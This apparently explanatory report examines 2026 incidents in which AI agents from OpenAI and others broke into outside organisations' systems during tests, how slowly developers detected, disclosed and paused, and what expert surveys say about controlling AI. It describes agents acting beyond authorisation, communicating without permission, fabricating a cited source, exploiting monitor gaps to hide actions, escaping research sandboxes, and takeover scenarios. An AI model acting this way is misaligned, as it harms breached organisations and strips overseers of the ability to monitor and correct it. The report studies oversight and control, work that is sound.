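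The released documents also show that the date an incident is made public is a poor guide to when people knew about it. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Albanese announced the breach six days later. The portal had been offline for more than a week by then, so the wait did little further harm in this case. But a company and a government can both have reasons to keep an incident quiet.

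### The faster responses

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, responded much faster. According to OpenAI's account of tests by outside organisations, an agent using its GPT-5.6 Sol model took actions that the institute considered unsanctioned during the institute's hacking tests. The runs had ended and been isolated within an hour of an alert on 28 July. The institute ran the tests itself and did not have to persuade another organisation to act. This response time doesn't include however long the agent had been acting before the alert.

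OpenAI's control loop also seems to have become faster. On 20 September, a configuration error gave one of its research models limited internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the training run. Judging by the company's figures, it began a wider pause the same day. If so, it went from event to correction in less than a day, compared with eight and a half days in July. This is the year's best evidence that a developer improved its control loop after a failure, but one case can't establish a trend, and the comparison would leave out any breach that the monitors missed.

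The dates for other developers support fewer conclusions. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Anthropic may have taken months to notice the first cases, or noticed early and taken months to investigate, and these faults would need different remedies. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, so OpenAI's slowness was not unusual, though OpenAI has published more about it.

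### What an incident count can measure

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted about 340 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day. It gathers them from public reports, such as posts by users whose AI system ignored an instruction or hid a mistake. An incident is therefore counted only if someone notices the behaviour, recognises it as wrong, and posts about it where the centre will find it.

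A change at any of these steps changes the count. If publicity leads people to post 4 per cent of the incidents they could have noticed, up from about 2 per cent, the count doubles even though the systems behave as before. The 30 days included the Hugging Face and OpenAI announcements, which probably made people look harder and post more. Twice as many people using agents will also produce about twice as many incidents, even if each agent is just as reliable. Later, people may get used to such behaviour and stop posting about it, and the count would fall without the systems improving.

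A daily count also doesn't give a rate. Klarna's assistant alone handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, so 340 incidents across all AI systems would be tiny relative to use. But the count misses some of the most serious cases. The Medicare breach was already seven weeks old when the 30 days ended, and no member of the public could have posted about it.

Company records are a better source because they don't depend on anyone's decision to post. OpenAI is searching records of billions of test and training runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. According to Information Age, the search involves about 50 petabytes of data and some 7,000 specialised chips, and costs more than $500,000 a day. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents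 involving its agents.

That figure isn't a rate either, and it depends on how hard OpenAI looks. But a developer with such records could draw a random sample each month, apply the same definition of an incident every time, and publish the rate per million runs. It should also report severity, because the total can hide a rise in serious incidents. In a training run for the model mainly behind the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level while the more serious kind rose sharply.

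### Disclosure from September to November

On 16 September, OpenAI set itself deadlines for reporting model misalignment. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the targets are six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a little more work, with no fixed date for complex ones.

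Cases that affect another organisation are usually complex. The Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), and the Medicare breach was missing from the six reports although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible in such cases. So the firm deadlines apply to the incidents that outsiders least need to hear about quickly. A better rule would set a deadline of a day or two for telling an affected organisation and a longer one for telling the public, who can usually do less to limit the harm.

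OpenAI also warned that its six reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. They are still useful because they describe cases that nobody outside would have noticed. In one case from October 2025, a model could not find a source it needed, so it put a file online and cited it. The public learned of this 11 months later.

Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitors' view, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

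This finding matters more than another ordinary incident would, because every detection time in the table depends on a sensor that the agents didn't switch off or avoid. If agents can hide their actions, a month without alerts may mean that nothing happened or that the monitors missed something. To tell which, an overseer needs a second source of evidence that the agents can't reach, such as reports from the organisations affected, which is how OpenAI found out in July.

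### Stopping a run, a model and a release

OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin halting the hacking tests, and longer to stop the models. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the incident. On 29 July they found another version and shut that down too. A company that runs many copies of many versions can't be sure it has stopped a model until it knows where every copy is. OpenAI says it is now building tools to find and halt tests across the whole company.

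OpenAI's training pauses were broader, and the company chose when to begin and end each one. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff ran smaller ones to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

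KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called the September pause the second in three months. Its headline linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites, but OpenAI later gave the research model's internet access as the reason. The pause covered OpenAI's most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and internal use on 1 October.

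Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, including reaching the live internet. OpenAI says it then fixed the weaknesses, restricted internet access, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, though that doesn't rule out a route that takes more effort. Even so, this was a real test of a control mechanism, and OpenAI used the results to repair the mechanism before restarting.

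The public heard about the pause within about five days but did not learn that it had ended until 23 October, more than three weeks later. No outside body had to approve the restart. If a developer announced its conditions for restarting when a pause began, and published an independent check of them before the pause ended, others could at least see whether it had met its own standard.

Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a release is the easiest kind of stop to get right, because the company has time to decide, no customer yet depends on the model, and nobody has to find and shut down copies in other people's hands. But it gives no protection against what a model does inside the company,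 and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted hacking tests by outside organisations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The rest of its training could continue. A narrow pause disrupts less work, so a company can use it sooner and more often, but it helps only if the company has correctly identified the dangerous work. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, which left out some tests in which agents used tools.

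### Who can slow the industry

Both companies paused without a legal order, which suggests that competition does not make stopping impossible. The pauses were short, though, and each company could expect to catch up afterwards. A six-month pause while rivals carried on would be a much harder test.

Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was in its earlier safety policy but not in the version that took effect on 24 February, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable case for this, because a careful developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every company followed the same rule, none would pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

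A solution therefore needs several companies to slow down together. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the speed of AI development, as did *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, and Elon Musk expressed support. OpenAI's new head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed", The Indian Express reports.

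Outside evaluators would improve detection. For example, they could have examined the signals from May and June, which the independent review in August did not cover. But they would not slow anyone down unless somebody had to act on their findings. That depends on the second and third steps, which neither company committed to taking alone.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the investor David Sacks also opposed it. Opponents argue that tight rules would slow innovation and weaken the country against China. This is a serious objection to a pause by American companies alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that includes China or to reporting rules, which would hardly slow research. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies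 signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

So the power to stop still belongs mainly to the developers. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this. Such a law could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI recording the Medicare breach and sending its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

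### How reassuring the year was

The harm from the known incidents was limited. In the Hugging Face case, the agents got into production systems and copied four private code repositories, but OpenAI's customers were unaffected and Hugging Face contained the intrusion. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records in Australia, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Both companies then accepted delays to their research, which is some evidence that they took the problem seriously.

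Most of the incidents also happened in tests, several of them with safeguards turned down so that researchers could see what the models could do. OpenAI's customers use versions with more protection. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production tools and instructions could cut agents' tendency to break into systems outside the test by more than 99 per cent. If that holds up, the incidents make products already on sale look more dangerous than they are. They are better evidence of the danger inside the companies, where the newest models run first and often with fewer safeguards.

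The limited harm is weaker evidence of control than it seems, because the agents' goals were mostly what limited it. In July, the agents were looking for answers to a test, and in June one was looking for health statistics. They had enough access to do much more damage, and for days or weeks nobody who could have stopped them knew what they were doing. An agent with a more destructive goal and the same head start would have faced the same detectors. Hugging Face's response is the clearest exception, since its staff stopped the agents while they were still a threat.

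The published cases also include only incidents that somebody found. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching old records, and not every developer has spent as much on looking. Such searches are more likely to find agents that left traces than agents that hid their traces, so the true detection times are probably longer than those in the table.

One test of control would be whether a developer notices any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and begins to stop it, within 24 hours. OpenAI would have failed that test in June and again in July. It may have passed a similar one in September, though the access then was to the internet and the company was already on high alert. Once responders understood that something serious was happening, they usually acted within hours. A fair test for 2027 would be whether developers find the next incidents before the affected organisations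 do, including when nothing has recently gone wrong.

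## What experts believe about whether AI can be controlled

The agents behind the 2026 incidents were not superintelligent, so those incidents can't settle whether people could control superintelligent systems. Researchers' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from about zero to near certainty. Surveys show how common each view is among respondents, and some help explain why they disagree.

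### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10 per cent replied, and two-thirds of the 111 participants were academics. Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements, several of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

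Respondents who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". Those with the other outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tended to expect advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Overall, 35 per cent of respondents agreed that people can always switch AI off, and 51 per cent expected self-preservation drives.

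People with the tool outlook knew less about safety research. Among participants who knew the term "scalable oversight", 15 per cent thought people could always switch AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Among those who knew about instrumental convergence, 29 per cent expected AI to remain a tool without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Only 21 per cent of all participants knew about instrumental convergence at least fairly well. The most worried participants, however, knew slightly less about ordinary machine-learning methods.

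Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Participants barely changed their minds after reading a short passage about AI risk, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test of Field's explanation. The groups are also small. About 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15 per cent is about four people, and the averages Field gives for safety researchers are consistent with a group of only seven.

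Experts also do not divide neatly into two camps. In the same survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### The question about inability to control AI

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, from October 2023, which 2,778 people answered (15 per cent of those contacted). Each participant saw one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

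| Cause named in the question | Answers | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Logically, the estimate in the second row should not be higher than the one in the first, because any extinction caused by uncontrollable AI is also caused by advances in AI. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

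AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024, before any of the incidents of 2026, and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 of 19,874 people (10 per cent) replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. For the general question, the median doubled to 10 per cent, but the average rose only to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can double a median. Portfolio reports an average of 18.2 per cent for the three questions combined, but gives no separate figure for the one about control.

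Researchers can take this risk seriously and still worry more about something else. In the same survey, 83 per cent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Asked to name the main danger of the next ten years, 38 per cent chose malicious use, 28 per cent chose economic and political effects, and fewer chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

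The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, while others called it low. A third group thought nobody knows enough to give a number, so an average of the estimates would leave them out.

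### Two collective assessments

More than 100 independent experts guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. According to the Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, the report says AI systems have begun to develop some of the abilities they would need to escape human control, but those abilities are still too weak for them to do so. The report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk of losing control "unusually ambiguous".

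The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), explains some of that ambiguity. According to the report, researchers have described only in general terms how loss of control might lead to catastrophe. The report adds that loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

In September 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report. According to Hindustan Times, the panel treated loss of control as a practical threshold rather than science fiction, the point at which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Panel member Qinghua Lu said safeguards must cover both the AI and the system around it, and must stay effective as agents become more capable.

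OpenAI lost control of its agents in July by the panel's definition, because for days nobody there knew what they had to stop. The safety report appears to use "loss of control" for something larger and harder to reverse, which would explain why it seems to contradict the panel. A headline that experts see "no loss of control" or "loss of control already" may therefore reflect a choice of definition. Still, the July events show that agents can escape supervision for a while without being more capable than people in general, which weakens one reassurance.

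### Individual judgements

Named experts often estimate the probability of "doom", but they are rarely estimating the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts give no time frame and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or a broader catastrophe.

| Expert | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe | Unspecified |
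| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | Unspecified |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Yann LeCun | About zero | Existential catastrophe | Unspecified |

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also attributes an estimate of about 50 per cent to Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. That could be consistent with 10 per cent in a decade if he expects most of the risk to come later. He told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

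The experts' reasons are more useful than their numbers. In November 2026, Stuart Russell asked how people could "retain power forever" over entities far more powerful than themselves. He thinks significant losses of control are already happening, and cites the OpenAI agents that took over part of the company's computing infrastructure while pursuing a goal people had given them, to do well in a test. He warned that the next such event could as easily happen in financial markets. His example is good evidence that a badly specified goal can defeat today's supervision, but weaker evidence about whether people can keep control forever.

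Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, believes his company is trying its best but is concerned that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one. His concern is credible because he knows the research well and his employer gains little from him admitting it publicly. Still, the lack of a plan is weaker evidence that superintelligence can't be controlled than a failed plan would be, because somebody might yet find one.

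In UofL News' *Q&A* (2024), Yampolskiy's main reason for doubting that people can control superintelligence is that less capable agents have never stayed in charge of more capable ones indefinitely. He wants developers to prove that a safety mechanism works at any level of intelligence before they build superintelligence. But nobody has yet tried to control a superintelligent system, so there are no successes or failures to learn from.

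LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, expects humans to keep control of AI. He has argued that intelligence doesn't make a system want to dominate, and that engineers can build limits into its objectives. Russell could reply that the agents in July didn't need a desire to dominate to break into another company. That objection doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, which would restrict what a system can access, whatever its goals.

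Some warnings are about the near future. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Dario Amodei warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Even with a date, his warning may be hard to test, because he can credit the safeguards if no takeover happens.

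### How much weight opinions can bear

Low response rates leave room for large errors. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51 per cent of the people who answered gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10 per cent. That is about 760 people, or 4 per cent of everyone AI Impacts invited, and in principle almost all the others could disagree with them.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives good reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to doubt such an extreme bias. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and participants were paid. In 2023, people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 per cent. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to compile its invitation list.

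Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put a similar question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their average estimate was 50.5 per cent, three times that of the AI researchers in 2023, though small differences in wording may have contributed. Irving's estimate comes from video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Its staff found interviewees through their own contacts and acknowledge that safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may instead attract people who are optimistic about the field.

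Wording can matter even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction in these terms promotes the idea. A lower threshold for catastrophe can also produce much higher numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

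Nobody can check estimates of extinction the way a weather forecaster can check many forecasts of a 10 per cent chance of rain, by seeing whether it rains on about one such day in ten. Ten years without extinction would be 90 per cent likely on Hubinger's estimate and nearly certain on LeCun's, so that outcome would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates.

Experts' forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check than their views on control, and some have been poor. In 2023, their combined forecast was that AI would take 22 years to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Three years later, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, cited in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Some of the results may contain errors, but 22 years already looks far too long. Expertise in AI therefore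 doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it, though this doesn't show that experts also underestimate the difficulty of control.

Surveys can still refute claims about what experts believe. Grace points out that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, but the survey answers show that many do. These answers are a reason to investigate the risk, but a poor basis for choosing between a 5 per cent and a 20 per cent estimate of it.

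### The facts in dispute

Moderate disagreements about several facts can produce vastly different estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires AI to surpass people, pursue goals that conflict with theirs, escape correction and cause permanent harm. Giving each step an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, puts the overall risk at 41 per cent, while giving each step 20 per cent puts it at 0.16 per cent.

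The first dispute is over whether existing methods can produce AGI. Only 27 per cent of Field's participants thought that existing machine-learning methods could. In the Cybernews poll, 52 per cent thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 22 per cent thought it already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. People who expect AGI to take longer also expect more time to develop controls.

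Experts also disagree about how fast AI will advance. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff may be less sceptical because they can see unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join those companies.

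Experts also disagree about what motivations AI systems will have. One sceptic in Field's survey wrote that language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". The July break-in suggests that this question matters less than people with either outlook assume, because an assigned goal was enough to lead to it. The break-in doesn't show that AI systems will resist shutdown to preserve themselves.

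Experts also disagree about whether people can always switch a system off. OpenAI stopped the models behind the break-in, but only after days of searching for every version. Hubinger and Irving doubt that today's safety methods will keep working for much more capable systems. Nobody can test that directly because those systems don't exist yet.

The remaining dispute is over whether people will keep limits on AI in place. Aguirre expects competition to weaken those limits, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to maintain them. Irving doesn't share Aguirre's view of competition, even though he puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. He thinks companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another and that any of them could stop on its own.
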